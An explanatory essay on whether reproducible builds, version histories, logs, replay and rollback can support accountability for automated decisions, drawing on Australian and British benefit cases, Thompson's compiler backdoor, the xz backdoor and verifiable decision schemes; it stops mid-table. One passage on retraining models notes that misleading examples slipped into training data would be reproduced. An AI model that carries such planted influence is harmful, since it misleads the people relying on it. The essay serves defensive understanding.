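# Reproducibility, versioning and rollback as accountability mechanisms in automated systems

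## What accountability requires and what engineering records offer

Reproducibility, versioning and rollback are software engineering practices used to find and repair mistakes. Reproducibility means that other people can repeat a process, such as building or running a program, and get the same result. Versioning means keeping each successive state of a program or dataset under its own identifier, and rollback means returning to an earlier one. Now that software makes or carries out decisions that officials, clerks and managers used to make, some engineers think good records can also do much of what a responsible person's accountability did.

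The best-known statement of the contrary view is a page attributed to an internal IBM training course of 1979: "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision". The software developer Simon Willison, in *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025), traced the image to a Twitter post of February 2017. The only evidence for the date is the word of the person who posted it, who confirmed that the page came from IBM training in 1979. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and found nothing, which may mean little, since branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived.

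The opposing claim is roughly that a responsible person adds little if anyone can check what ran, on what inputs and with what result. This idea underlies the computer scientist Edward Felten's case for re-running decisions. Andy Masley's *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* makes a blunter version of the claim, aimed at the slide itself. Masley grants that nobody can socially punish a computer, but he considers punishment a clumsy way to improve behaviour and points out that engineers have stronger ones. They can watch a machine constantly, rewrite the part that failed and replace every copy. A self-driving car that hits an animal has cameras on all sides and a company's name painted on it, whereas a human driver may speed away before anyone reads the number plate.

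Much of this is right, but a good deal of it is about companies. In Masley's example, the firm, not the car, responds to complaints, because bad publicity costs it money. Someone whose benefit payment has stopped can't switch to a rival agency, so the pressure has to come from elsewhere, usually from a rule that obliges the agency to explain itself to somebody with power over it.

### Accountability as a relation

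The word "accountability" grew out of record-keeping. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), repeats a history that starts in 1085, when William I required England's property holders to count what they owned, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Over the centuries the word stopped referring mainly to bookkeeping, and the direction of accountability reversed, so that authorities now account to citizens.

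Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens argues that without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information. Consequences range from fines to the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman who can only make recommendations still counts as a forum, because parliament can put pressure on the minister.

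Scholars disagree about that last element. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) compares Bovens's definition with one by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, which includes the right to punish an actor for failing to explain its conduct but treats punishment for the conduct itself as a separate matter. An agency that fully explains an unlawful decision has met Lindberg's requirement, but it still faces judgement under Bovens's definition.

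Bovens also denies that transparency is enough, since openness doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise what it can see. A complete log on a public website may have no reader with the standing to ask questions about it. Software engineers have tended to overlook this. An earlier survey cited by Kacianka and Pretschner found that computer scientists often implement something and call it accountability. Part of the trouble is that the word has two meanings, which Bovens separates in *Two Concepts of Accountability*: a virtue that an organisation or official can display, and a mechanism through which a forum can call an actor to account. "Accountable software" usually refers to the virtue, but the slide makes sense only as a remark about the mechanism.

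An Australian case helps to distinguish accountability from similar ideas. Australian job seekers must complete tasks such as attending appointments in return for income support. Until April 2022, the law stated that if someone persistently failed to do so without a reasonable excuse, the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", which obliged the decision-maker to consider whether cancellation suited the person's circumstances. But nobody changed the software, so whenever an official at Services Australia, which delivers the payments, recorded a failure without an excuse, the system still cancelled the payment automatically. The person then had to wait four weeks and reapply. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concluded that these cancellations, which affected 964 people before the government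 paused them in July 2024, were unlawful.

Causal responsibility concerns what produced an outcome. The software, the official's entry and the failure to update the code all produced these cancellations. Kacianka and Pretschner call causality a prerequisite for accountability, but it is not sufficient, since a fallen tree can cause damage without being accountable for it. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which usually depends on what people knew and could have done. An official who followed the established procedure in good faith may deserve no blame. Legal liability is exposure to a legal penalty or remedy, and an organisation can be liable even if no individual in it behaved badly.

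Answerability, the part of accountability that consists of owing and giving reasons, is closer to what engineering records offer. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) gives the example of a loan applicant, who can ask a financial advisor for the reasons behind a refusal and, if the reasons are poor, go to the advisor's supervisor or a regulator. Such reasons have to justify the decision. "The program still applied a rule that Parliament had replaced" is a good causal explanation of a cancelled payment, and engineers could establish it from their records, but it gives the job seeker no reason to accept the decision.

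### Five tasks and the records that might serve them

The political scientist Johan Olsen, whom *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, describes accountability as work: establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct and to the reasons given for it, and building the capacity to sanction. For decisions that involve software it helps to cut the work up a little differently. The facts come apart into two, because people can know exactly what happened to a claimant and still not know which program did it. Repair also needs a place of its own, since a person without income generally wants the money back before anyone's resignation. That gives five tasks:

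1. Establish what acted: which program, in which version, with which settings, and which people.
2. Establish what it did, on what information.
3. Judge whether that was right.
4. Identify who answers, meaning who must explain the decision and face any consequences.
5. Put things right.

Programmers write source code, which people can read and edit. A compiler, itself a program, translates source code into a compiled program, which a machine can execute but people can read only with difficulty. A build is the whole process of turning source code into a compiled program. A reproducible build is one that anyone can repeat from the same source code, build instructions and environment to get a bit-for-bit identical program.

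A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing one character of a file changes its hash, so two people can check that they hold the same program by comparing hashes. Version control is software that stores the successive states of source code and records who submitted each change and when. A log is a list of events that a system writes as it runs. In a replay, someone runs the same program again on the recorded inputs to check the recorded output. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with what somebody expected. A validation report presents such evidence for a whole system. Rollback returns software or data to an earlier recorded state.

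| Record or mechanism | Task it might serve | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build, compared by hash | Establish what acted | A match between the program and source code that people can read |
| Version history | Establish what acted; identify who answers | The version current on a given date; the names attached to each change |
| Log | Establish what it did; put things right | Inputs, outputs and times; a list of the people affected |
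| Replay | Establish what it did | A check that the recorded inputs give the recorded output |
| Tests and validation reports | Judge whether it was right | Results measured against expectations that somebody wrote down |
| Rollback | Put things right | An earlier state of the software or data |

The table lists what each record could do if people kept it properly and someone looked at it. Even then, the records help little with the third and fourth tasks. Tests help establish whether a decision was right only to the extent that the expectations behind them were right. The name in a version history is that of whoever typed the change, who may have had no authority over the policy.

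### Five questions about a stopped payment

Suppose an Australian job seeker wants to know who or what stopped her payment in 2023. An official and a program acted, one after the other. A version history could show that the cancellation rule in the code predated the 2022 amendment. That would be the most useful fact in the case, but only to a reader who knew about the amendment.

A British case shows how an organisation can get this first question wrong. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants whom travel records had flagged as possibly living abroad. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC's pilot had looked for absences over the previous 12 months, while the full rollout used five years of data. The change was unintended, and HMRC discovered it only after the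 rollout had begun because the share of claimants who matched stayed about the same. A versioned record of the matching criteria would probably have exposed the change if anyone had compared the pilot and rollout versions. HMRC also told the auditors that its staff, rather than an automated process, decided on each suspension, so a complete account of what acted would have to include people working from a computer-generated list.

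The Australian job seeker could rely on an ordinary log of what the system did, which recorded a failure, a cancelled payment and a date. British claimants had a harder time because the inputs were unreliable. The travel data came mainly from details that passengers give before a journey, and included people who never boarded. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reported on a mother whom the data showed taking a flight when she was in hospital with sepsis and had not even checked in. Others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home over the land border from Ireland, so no flight record could show their return. Replay would not have helped any of them, because the same false or partial record produces the same match every time.

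The Australian records would mislead most about whether the decision was right. A replay would reproduce each cancellation exactly, and under the old law the automatic step would have been correct. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which sets the policy, tested its software before each release, but against business rules, its own statement of how the system should behave. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not be assured that those tests compared the system with the law.

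In Britain the judgement depended on going back to the claimants. HMRC eventually confirmed that 59% of them were eligible and that 38% of the claims were fraudulent or incorrect. The 59% figure may be somewhat high, because HMRC had begun to accept confirmation by telephone without documents, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence. Neither figure shows whether an agency should suspend payments before checking eligibility. HMRC changed its policy in March 2026 and began giving claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments.

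Australian social security law assigns formal responsibility for automated decisions without relying on logs. It treats a decision made by an authorised computer program as a decision of DEWR's Secretary, the head of the department. Responsibility was less clear inside the department, where the policy team thought the lawyers understood how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the amendment implied.

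HMRC had not appointed a single senior owner for its scheme. At a workshop in May 2025, staff removed an upfront check of payroll records, largely because the temporary workers available for the rollout lacked the experience to do it. The check had taken out 12% of matches during the pilot. A change record could have listed everyone at the workshop. But HMRC's internal auditors later concluded that people at that level should not have been making such decisions without more scrutiny, so a claimant who relied on those names would have gone to the wrong people. Kacianka and Pretschner describe a common management approach that guards against this by allowing any number of people to be responsible for doing a task but making exactly one accountable for it.

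The remaining requirement is to put things right. Rolling back the Australian software would not have helped, because the earlier versions also applied the old rule. Even stopping it was difficult, and 45 more people received automated cancellations under a related provision after the Secretary decided to pause. HMRC could at least restore money, and it had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November 2025. Compensation for the weeks without them has been small, totalling £3,200 for 51 claimants by April 2026. In Australia, DEWR is using data from its own systems to identify people to invite to claim compensation. It scheduled the first invitations for October 2026, more than two years after the cancellations stopped.

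## Reproducible builds: matching a program to its source code

People normally read a program's source code to find out what it does, but most users get the compiled program from somebody else. Reading the source code therefore helps only if the compiled program was built from it. A reviewer who found the outdated cancellation rule in the Australian payment system's source code would still have needed some reason to think that the running system contained that rule.

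### Thompson's compiler

The programmer Ken Thompson (1984) explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why compiling the source code oneself doesn't solve this problem. He built an attack from three pieces.

He started with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Writing one is an old programming puzzle, and such a program can contain any amount of extra material and print that too.

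The compiler for the C language is itself a C program. Suppose its programmers want it to accept a new symbol, `\v`, for a character whose numeric code is 11. The first time, they have to write the number 11 in the compiler's source code. After compiling and installing that version, they can delete the number and define `\v` simply as `\v`, because the installed compiler already turns the symbol into 11. Every later compiler will also turn `\v` into 11, although the number no longer appears in the source code.

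Thompson then used the same method to hide a backdoor. He added code to the compiler that inserted the backdoor whenever it compiled `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords. The resulting `login` accepted either the user's real password or another one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this, so he added more code that copied both additions into the new compiler whenever the compiler compiled itself. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both additions from the source code. From then on, clean source code for the compiler produced a corrupted compiler, which turned clean source code for `login` into a corrupted `login`.

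Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they did not write entirely themselves, and that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote it. Fourné, Wermke and colleagues, in *It's like flossing your teeth*, consider this advice far harder to follow now, because a program may depend on other people's software through tens or hundreds of layers. They cite the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, which supplied software to several branches of the US government. The attackers corrupted the system that built the product without changing its source code, so the company signed the malicious version with its own keys.

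### How a reproducible build works

Lamb and Zacchiroli's *Reproducible Builds* requires every build from the same versions of the source code and build dependencies (the compiler, libraries and other tools that the build uses) to give the same result "no matter the environment in which the build is performed". The usual definition, which the Reproducible Builds project also uses, is less strict because it lets builders keep the environment the same.

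The first step in reproducing a build is to keep its inputs the same. With each build, Debian, a free operating system that volunteers maintain, saves a file listing the exact versions of the source code and every dependency, along with hashes of the finished packages.

Even with the same inputs, two builds often differ for trivial reasons. Timestamps are by far the most common cause, because many tools write the current date into their output. The project's remedy is a standard setting that gives every tool the same date, usually that of the last change to the source code. Some compilers also record the folder where the build took place, so a program that Lamb built in `/home/lamby/tmp` would differ from one that Zacchiroli built in `/home/zack/tmp`. Compilers now have options to record relative paths instead. Computers may also list the files in a folder in any order, so a build that processes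 them as listed can produce different results on different machines. Sorting the list first fixes this. Other differences come from random numbers, parallel tasks that finish in a different order, and old data left in unused memory.

Someone else then reconstructs the recorded environment, builds the program again and compares the hashes. A match means that the program came from that source code, unless the same corruption affected both builds. Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that many independent builders could publish their hashes and users could accept the one that at least half of them report. No practical system for reaching such a consensus existed when they wrote. The comparison also requires a copy of the program, which someone who uses it through an agency's server doesn't have.

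A mismatch usually has a harmless cause, but it can expose a real fault. When testers compared two builds of GBrowse, a program for viewing genomes, a key that was meant to be secret differed between them. The build was generating the key, so everyone who installed the same finished package got the same one.

### Checking the compiler

Rebuilding does not by itself defeat Thompson's attack. If all the builders use the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted program, and their hashes will match.

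David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), developed an answer from a suggestion by Henry Spencer. The tester has a suspect compiler, its source code and a different compiler that the tester trusts. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built with itself, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compile the suspect's source code with the trusted compiler. The result will differ from the suspect byte for byte, because different compilers generate different machine code, but it should behave as the source code specifies.
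2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new compiler with the suspect, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler is clean, it and the new compiler should match, because compilers that behave identically produced both from the same source code. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's additions, the new compiler will lack them, since neither the source code nor the trusted compiler could have supplied them. The test works only if compiling the same code twice gives the same bytes, so it depends on reproducible builds.

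According to Wheeler's page on the technique, the "trusted" second compiler can be slow, or even malicious in some other way, as long as nothing in it interferes with this test. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack has happened. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one he had deliberately corrupted.

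A match means that people can find out what the compiler does by reading its source code, though they may still object to what it does. In 2016, users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly inserting usage-data collection code into the programs it compiled. Wheeler says his test would not typically detect this kind of behavior.

Thompson did carry out the attack, though he never released the compiler publicly. A mistake in his code made the compiler one byte longer each time someone recompiled it. Its users noticed and experimented until they broke the self-copying part. Thompson was not sure they ever realised what had happened.

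Wheeler knows of one public use of his method on a real compiler, GNU Mes, which developers use as a starting point for building a whole operating system. They compiled it on three Linux systems with three versions of GCC and got identical results each time. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three systems share so many components.

### Debian's figures and its 2026 rule

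When Debian's developers first rebuilt its archive in September 2013, they could reproduce 24% of the packages. Repairs to a few shared tools raised this to 67% by January 2014. In *Lots of progress for Debian's reproducible builds*, Edge (2015) reported more than 80% a year later. Most of the later progress came from fixing packages one at a time.

Debian now measures reproducibility in two ways, which test different things. In its controlled tests, a server builds each package twice in environments that are as different as possible. It makes more than 30 changes for the second build, including setting the clock 18 months ahead, changing the language and the machine's name, and reversing the order of files. This comes close to testing Lamb and Zacchiroli's strict definition, but nobody installs either of the resulting packages.

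A newer service, reproduce.debian.net, starts from the packages that Debian distributes. It reconstructs the build environment that Debian recorded for each package and tries to produce the same bytes. This is an easier test, but it checks what users want to know, which is whether the package they install matches its source code. The controlled figures below are from a Reproducible Builds project count from around late 2025, and the rebuild figures are from a talk by Holger Levsen (2026), a longtime project member, titled *reproduce.debian.net*. All are for amd64, the usual processor type in desktop computers and servers.

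| Debian packages | Controlled tests | Rebuilds of distributed packages, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable, where new versions arrive | 95.1% | 97.6% |
| Testing, which becomes the next release | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Current stable release | no figure | 95.6% |
| Security updates to the stable release | no figure | 82.7% |

The controlled figures include packages that failed to build. There were 490 of these among the 37,679 packages in testing, and another 761 built but came out differently. The low rate for security updates reflects only 15 problem packages, so it could change quickly, but these are the updates users have most reason to install in a hurry. Rates also vary by processor and were about 91% for two less common types.

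Since 9 May 2026, Debian's software has blocked new packages from entering testing if the rebuilding service can't reproduce them. Paul Gevers announced the rule in *bits from the release team*. It also blocks new versions of packages that have stopped being reproducible. Packages already in testing that have never been reproducible can stay for now. According to Levsen, the release team can also exempt whole groups of packages, as it has for those the installer uses, and can ignore results from particular types of processor.

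A maintainer who can't fix a package may request an exception, and Gevers asks them to explain why. This is a small example of accountability in Bovens's sense, since the maintainer owes the release team an explanation and the team can keep the package out. Levsen calls reaching 100% reproducibility "a political decision and nothing technical". He also urges others to set up rebuilding servers, so that users don't have to put all their trust in him.

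### What a rebuild would have caught in xz

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, was investigating a half-second delay in `ssh`, a program for logging in to remote machines. He traced it to a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan had spent about three years gaining trust within the project and inserting the pieces of the backdoor. On affected machines, the attacker could have run any command.

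In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Julien Malka (2025) explains that Jia Tan split the backdoor between two places. The malicious machine code was in the project's public version history, disguised as compressed test files. The instructions that extracted it and added it to the program were only in the release tarball, an archive of source files that maintainers prepare for each new version. Many Linux distributions build from the tarball.

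Rebuilding xz from the same tarball would not have exposed the backdoor, because both builds would have contained it and their hashes would have matched. For the same reason, Debian's 2026 rule would not have blocked the package.

Malka proposed building xz from both the release tarball and the public version history, then comparing the two programs. Without the tarball's extra instructions, the second build should contain no backdoor. When he tried this on NixOS, the Linux distribution he helps develop, the programs were identical. Jia Tan had aimed the attack at Debian and Fedora, and the script checked for a setting that NixOS didn't use. After Malka added the setting, the library built from the tarball was 48 kilobytes larger and contained a function that analysts had already linked to the backdoor. So the comparison could have caught the xz backdoor, but only on a system where it was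 active, and only if someone had thought to build from both sources.

Comparing the tarball directly with the version history is of limited use because maintainers routinely add generated files to make building easier, so legitimate tarballs often differ too. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) recommends making the tarball itself reproducible, so that anyone can regenerate it from the version history and compare hashes. The database project PostgreSQL already does this. In March 2026 Debian gained a service called debaudit, which checks the integrity and reproducibility of its source packages, according to Jean-Pierre Giraud on Debian's news feed.

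All these checks would have passed if Jia Tan had also put the instructions in the version history. Someone would have had to notice them by reading the code. Honest mistakes pass these checks too. The Australian cancellation software could have been reproducible and still contained the old rule.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Critics of Debian's rule object that reproducible packages would not have stopped any known attack on Debian. The maintainer of the Rust programming language in openSUSE, another Linux distribution, makes a broader case in a post also called *Reproducible Builds* (2024). The maintainer reviewed a public list of 78 attacks on software suppliers and judged that reproducible builds might have detected three. Simpler measures, such as better protection of signing keys, would also have dealt with those three. In 30 of the 78, the attackers tampered with source code.

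The post also says that reproducible builds would have missed the SolarWinds attack, because the compromised machines would have reproduced the same corrupted program. That is true only if every build runs on compromised machines. A separate, clean system would have produced a different program, and Wheeler made the opposite case in *Attack on SolarWinds could have been countered by reproducible builds*. The company would probably have had to run the check itself, since outsiders didn't have the source code, but one more case hardly changes the overall picture.

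The Reproducible Builds project replies that quick detection discourages people from attacking build servers or threatening developers. This may be right, but the record can't show whether it is, because attackers would leave the same evidence whether they were deterred or found it easier to corrupt source code.

The openSUSE maintainer also quotes the security researcher Tavis Ormandy, who argued that checking a program requires first building a trusted copy of it, and that anyone who has done so can use that copy instead. In *You don't need reproducible builds*, Morten Linderud (2020) replied that Ormandy was thinking of companies that supply both the program and its source code. With free software, people can get the source code independently of whoever distributes the compiled program. If a few organisations rebuild each package and publish the hashes, everyone else only has to compare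 hashes.

Reproducible builds are more valuable for establishing which program acted than for defending against attackers, where they seem to take a lot of effort for what they have caught so far. Establishing which program acted matters even when there has been no attack. Levsen points out that without reproducible builds, no one really knows whether a compiled program matches its source code, not even the people who built it. An investigator who relies on source code to explain a decision assumes that the two match.

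### Reproducing a trained model

Matching a program to its source is harder for AI models. Developers train a model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, to improve its performance on a large body of data. The finished weights are a little like a compiled program, but no source code specifies what they do. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Masayuki Hatta (2026) proposes treating training as a kind of build, so that outsiders could confirm that a set of weights came from the data and code the developer declared.

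Anyone trying to reproduce a model's weights exactly would need the same training data, the code that prepared it, the training program with all its settings, and the seed, which is the number from which the computer generates its random choices. Even the seed may not be enough, because those choices can also depend on how the developer's machines divided up the work. Software versions and hardware matter too. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different graphics processors may add them in different orders. Each training step builds on the last, so a tiny discrepancy can spread through all the weights.

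Engineers can control much of this. Hatta cites a 2022 project by Chen and colleagues, who recorded the random choices, replaced operations that gave varying results and reproduced seven models exactly, one of them commercial. More recently, the developers of SGLang, a system for running language models, helped make one form of training fully reproducible. (Getting a finished model to give the same answer twice is a related but separate problem.) But the developers of PyTorch, a common tool for training models, promise exact repetition only on the same type of machine and software version.

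Training data may be a bigger obstacle to reproducing a model than the arithmetic. Developers often can't lawfully share it because it includes copyrighted or personal material. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI allows for this by requiring only enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Hatta objects that similar data will not produce identical weights, so no one could use a hash to check the developer's account.

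Hatta's proposal has seven requirements. Developers would list every input, make training repeatable or state how much variation they allow, and disclose their hardware or supply software that compensates for hardware differences. Independent organisations would retrain models and publish hashes. A system that modifies itself would need a signed log of every change, and its modified training code would have to remain reproducible. Hatta concedes that no existing design has been shown to meet this last condition. Finally, the whole scheme would have to be affordable. Hatta does not think it meaningful to demand full reproduction of a trillion-weight model at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small, specialised models and letting checkers repeat only parts of a training run.

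Even an exact match would reveal less about a model than about ordinary software. An engineer who had confirmed the source code of a benefits system could look up the rule for cancelling payments, but the billions of documents used to train a model contain no such rule. If someone had slipped misleading examples into those documents, retraining would reproduce their effect.

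## Re-running a decision to check it

Knowing which program an agency used isn't enough to establish that the program produced a particular decision. An official may have overridden the program or run it on the wrong data. The obvious check is to run the program again on the same inputs and compare the results.

In *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2012 Princeton CITP blog post about airport security, the computer scientist Edward Felten argued that the public should be able to re-run a decision to check it. He separated two things that people want when they call for open algorithms in government. Transparency means that the public knows what the algorithm is. Accountability, as he used the word, means that the public can check whether officials executed it correctly in a particular case. The check is trivial if the algorithm and its inputs are public and the algorithm is deterministic, meaning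 that the same inputs always give the same output. Anyone can then run the algorithm and see whether the results match.

Felten defines accountability much more narrowly than Bovens does. In a follow-up post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, he required only that a "skeptical member of the public" be able to verify the output afterwards, not that anyone explain anything or face consequences. A court or an ombudsman would still find such a check useful, and Felten wanted it to work even when the algorithm involves chance or secret information.

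### A fair search at the airport

Suppose an airport's rule is to search 5% of passengers at random. A passenger who is stopped can't tell whether she was selected at random or because an officer disliked her appearance. Publishing the program wouldn't let her check, because it would draw new random numbers each time she ran it. Officials also can't publish the day's selections in the morning, because a smuggler who saw he was on the list wouldn't travel.

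Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* quotes Felten's solution at length. The TSA, the agency that screens passengers at American airports, would follow these steps:

1. Before the checkpoint opens, officials pick a secret number, R, and publish a commitment to it. This works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read R yet, and the officials can no longer change it.
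2. They roll dice in public to get another number, Q.
3. They add the two to get the day's key, K = R + Q. The public knows Q but not R, so it can't work out K.
4. A passenger gives her name, N. The officials put K and N into a selection function, S(K, N), which gives "yes" or "no", and they search her if the answer is "yes".
5. At the end of the day they open the commitment. The passenger adds R to Q, computes S(K, N) herself and compares the answer with the one she got that morning.

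For example, suppose R and Q run from 0 to 999,999, and totals start again from 0 after 999,999. If R is 730,412 and the dice give 508,133 for Q, then K is 238,545. The selection function could hash K together with each passenger's name and select anyone whose hash falls in the lowest 5% of possible values. Someone who has watched the dice still can't tell which of a million equally likely keys is K, but by the evening everyone can calculate it.

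Varma, in *Accountable algorithms*, explains that Felten needs R to make the selection unpredictable and Q, the dice roll, to make it random. Officials must commit to R before rolling the dice. Otherwise, they could try different values of R until one selected the person they wanted to search. If they used the same R every day, the selection would still be fair, but passengers who knew this could work out K as soon as they saw the dice.

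Felten's original post also dealt with a secret list of people whom the TSA always searches. Officials would commit to the list, and a passenger could later verify that they had been right to search her without finding out whether she was on the list or had been chosen at random. A reader pointed out that she could find out anyway by flying a few times, because someone who isn't on the list has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being searched three times in a row. Felten agreed, and replied that the TSA could make this harder by searching listed people only some of the time, though it would then miss some of them.

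Another reader asked why anyone who distrusted the TSA's algorithm should trust its checking procedure. Felten answered that nobody would have to, because any member of the public could repeat the calculation and check another person's claim that the TSA had cheated. Most passengers don't need to check, as long as enough of them do to reveal a pattern of cheating.

The scheme works well when officials search people they shouldn't, but less well when they let someone through as a favour. A passenger who benefits from breaking the rule has no reason to complain, and other people can check her case only if they know her name and what happened to her. The scheme also needs a reliable record of what the officer announced, because otherwise an accusation comes down to one person's word against another's.

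### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

Many decisions use rules and data that organizations have good reason to keep secret. If a tax authority published the signs it uses to detect fraud, tax cheats would avoid them. A lender can't publish its applicants' finances so that strangers can re-run its credit decisions. In the law review article *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) tried to make such decisions checkable without disclosing the rule or the data.

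Their goal is what they call procedural regularity. Each person should know that the decision-maker applied the same procedure to her as to everyone else, and did not design it to disadvantage her in particular. They derive this from the American constitutional principle of due process, and they think software can guarantee four parts of it:

- The decision-maker used the same rule for every decision.
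- It fixed the whole rule, and reliably recorded it, before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controlled any random inputs.

An agency can use a commitment to prove later that it fixed a document in advance. To commit, it can add a long random number, called the opening key, to the document and publish the hash of the two together. To open the commitment, the agency reveals the document and the key, and anyone can recompute the hash. It is practically impossible to find a different document and key that produce the same hash, or to learn anything useful about the document from the hash alone. Without the random number, anyone at Felten's airport could discover R by hashing all million possible values and seeing which one matched.

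An agency could publish a commitment to its decision program in an official gazette well before it used the program. This would prevent a corrupt tax authority from choosing a victim, guessing what her tax return would contain and writing a rule to catch it. If she later went to court, the judge could order the agency to hand over the program and then check that it matched the published commitment.

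But an agency can commit to meaningless data, or lose the key. A court could then presume that the missing evidence was unfavorable to the agency, as American courts may when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence, but by then the agency has made its decisions and nobody can check them. Kroll and colleagues would prevent this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why.

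A standard classroom example involves a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would be right about half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers give the friend strong evidence that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know which one is red.

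The proofs an agency would use are of the same kind but use much more advanced mathematics. The agency publishes separate commitments to its rule, to the inputs in a person's case and to the decision. It then proves that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed decision. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rule, the inputs or the decision. If the commitment to the rule is the same in every case, the agency used the same rule each time. The agency can also prove facts about the rule, such as that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if her recorded gender had been different.

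Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*, take a similar approach to the rules of economic mechanisms such as auctions. Publishing the rules lets participants check the outcome, but may reveal the designer's private costs. A trusted go-between could keep the secret, but might have to keep it for years.

### The visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues work through one case in detail, the lottery in which the US State Department offers about 50,000 immigrant visas a year to people from underrepresented countries. Applicants have sometimes suspected the government of picking people it likes. Winners can face reprisals at home from people who assume they helped American agencies. Programming errors and lax management also led to incorrect results in the 2012 lottery.

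Re-running the lottery would not have settled any suspicions. The software apparently took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would have produced different winners. The department couldn't publish the list of entrants either, because many of them don't want anyone to know they applied.

The usual fix is to record the program's seed so that anyone can repeat the draw exactly. But whoever picks the seed can choose the winners by trying thousands of seeds in a few minutes and keeping the best. One proposal is to combine a number from a public ceremony or an independent organisation, a secret number that the department has already committed to, and something unique to each application. The aim is to prevent cheating like that of an employee of the association that ran Hot Lotto, an American lottery, who went to prison for installing software on the computer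 that drew the numbers and using what it revealed to buy winning tickets.

The department would also commit to its software and to the list of applicants, then publish a zero-knowledge proof that the two produced the announced results. An applicant could check that the lottery was fair without learning who else had entered. But the proof would still be valid if the department added invented applicants to the list and gave any visas they won to its friends. Kroll and colleagues say this is difficult to rule out and point to methods from electronic voting.

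All this has to be part of the design from the start. An agency can't commit in advance to a rule it has already used, and it can't exactly re-run a program that didn't record its random seed.

### Finding the faulty machine

Felten's passenger deals with a single, known agency. On the internet, computers belonging to many organisations pass work to one another, and when something goes wrong each owner can blame the others. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that finds the faulty machine by replaying its log.

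Every machine records each message it sends or receives. Each entry in the log has a hash that covers both the entry and the previous entry's hash:

h(k) = H( h(k−1), sequence number, type, H(content) )

Here H is the hash function and k is the entry's position. Changing an old entry therefore changes every hash after it. Whenever a machine sends a message, it attaches its latest hash, signed with a key that only it holds. This gives the recipient proof of what the log contained at that moment. If the machine's owner later rewrites the log, its hashes will no longer match the signed one.

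Other machines act as witnesses. They collect these signed hashes from everyone who has dealt with a machine, which also exposes an owner who shows different logs to different people. They periodically request the log, load a clean copy of the software the machine is supposed to be running, feed it the recorded inputs and compare its outputs with the recorded ones. Any difference is evidence of a fault, and because the machine signed the log, a third party can check the evidence without trusting the witness. A machine that stops responding is harder to assess, because the network may be slow. The others can treat it as suspect and refuse to deal with it until it responds.

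Either the machine itself or at least one of its witnesses has to be honest. Tests of the system covered a file server, an email service and a video streaming service. In one test, three faulty machines in the email service tried to suppress a stored item by denying that it existed, and the system exposed them after their first false answer.

Programmers have to adapt their software to work with PeerReview, which is hard for a large program and may be impossible without its source code. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by running unmodified programs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer. The virtual machine records everything from outside that can affect the program, including the timing of hardware signals, so someone else can replay the run exactly.

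Also tampering with the recorder wouldn't help the computer's owner, because the signed hashes fix which messages the computer sent. If the proper software could not have sent those messages in reply to the ones it received, no recording will make the replay succeed.

The researchers tested this on Counterstrike, an online shooting game in which cheating was common. They downloaded 26 cheats, and the system could detect all of them. Unlike a virus scanner, which looks for known attacks, it needed no information about how the cheats worked, because any change that made the game behave differently from the clean copy caused the replay to fail.

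| Test | Ordinary system | With replayable logs |
|---|---|---|
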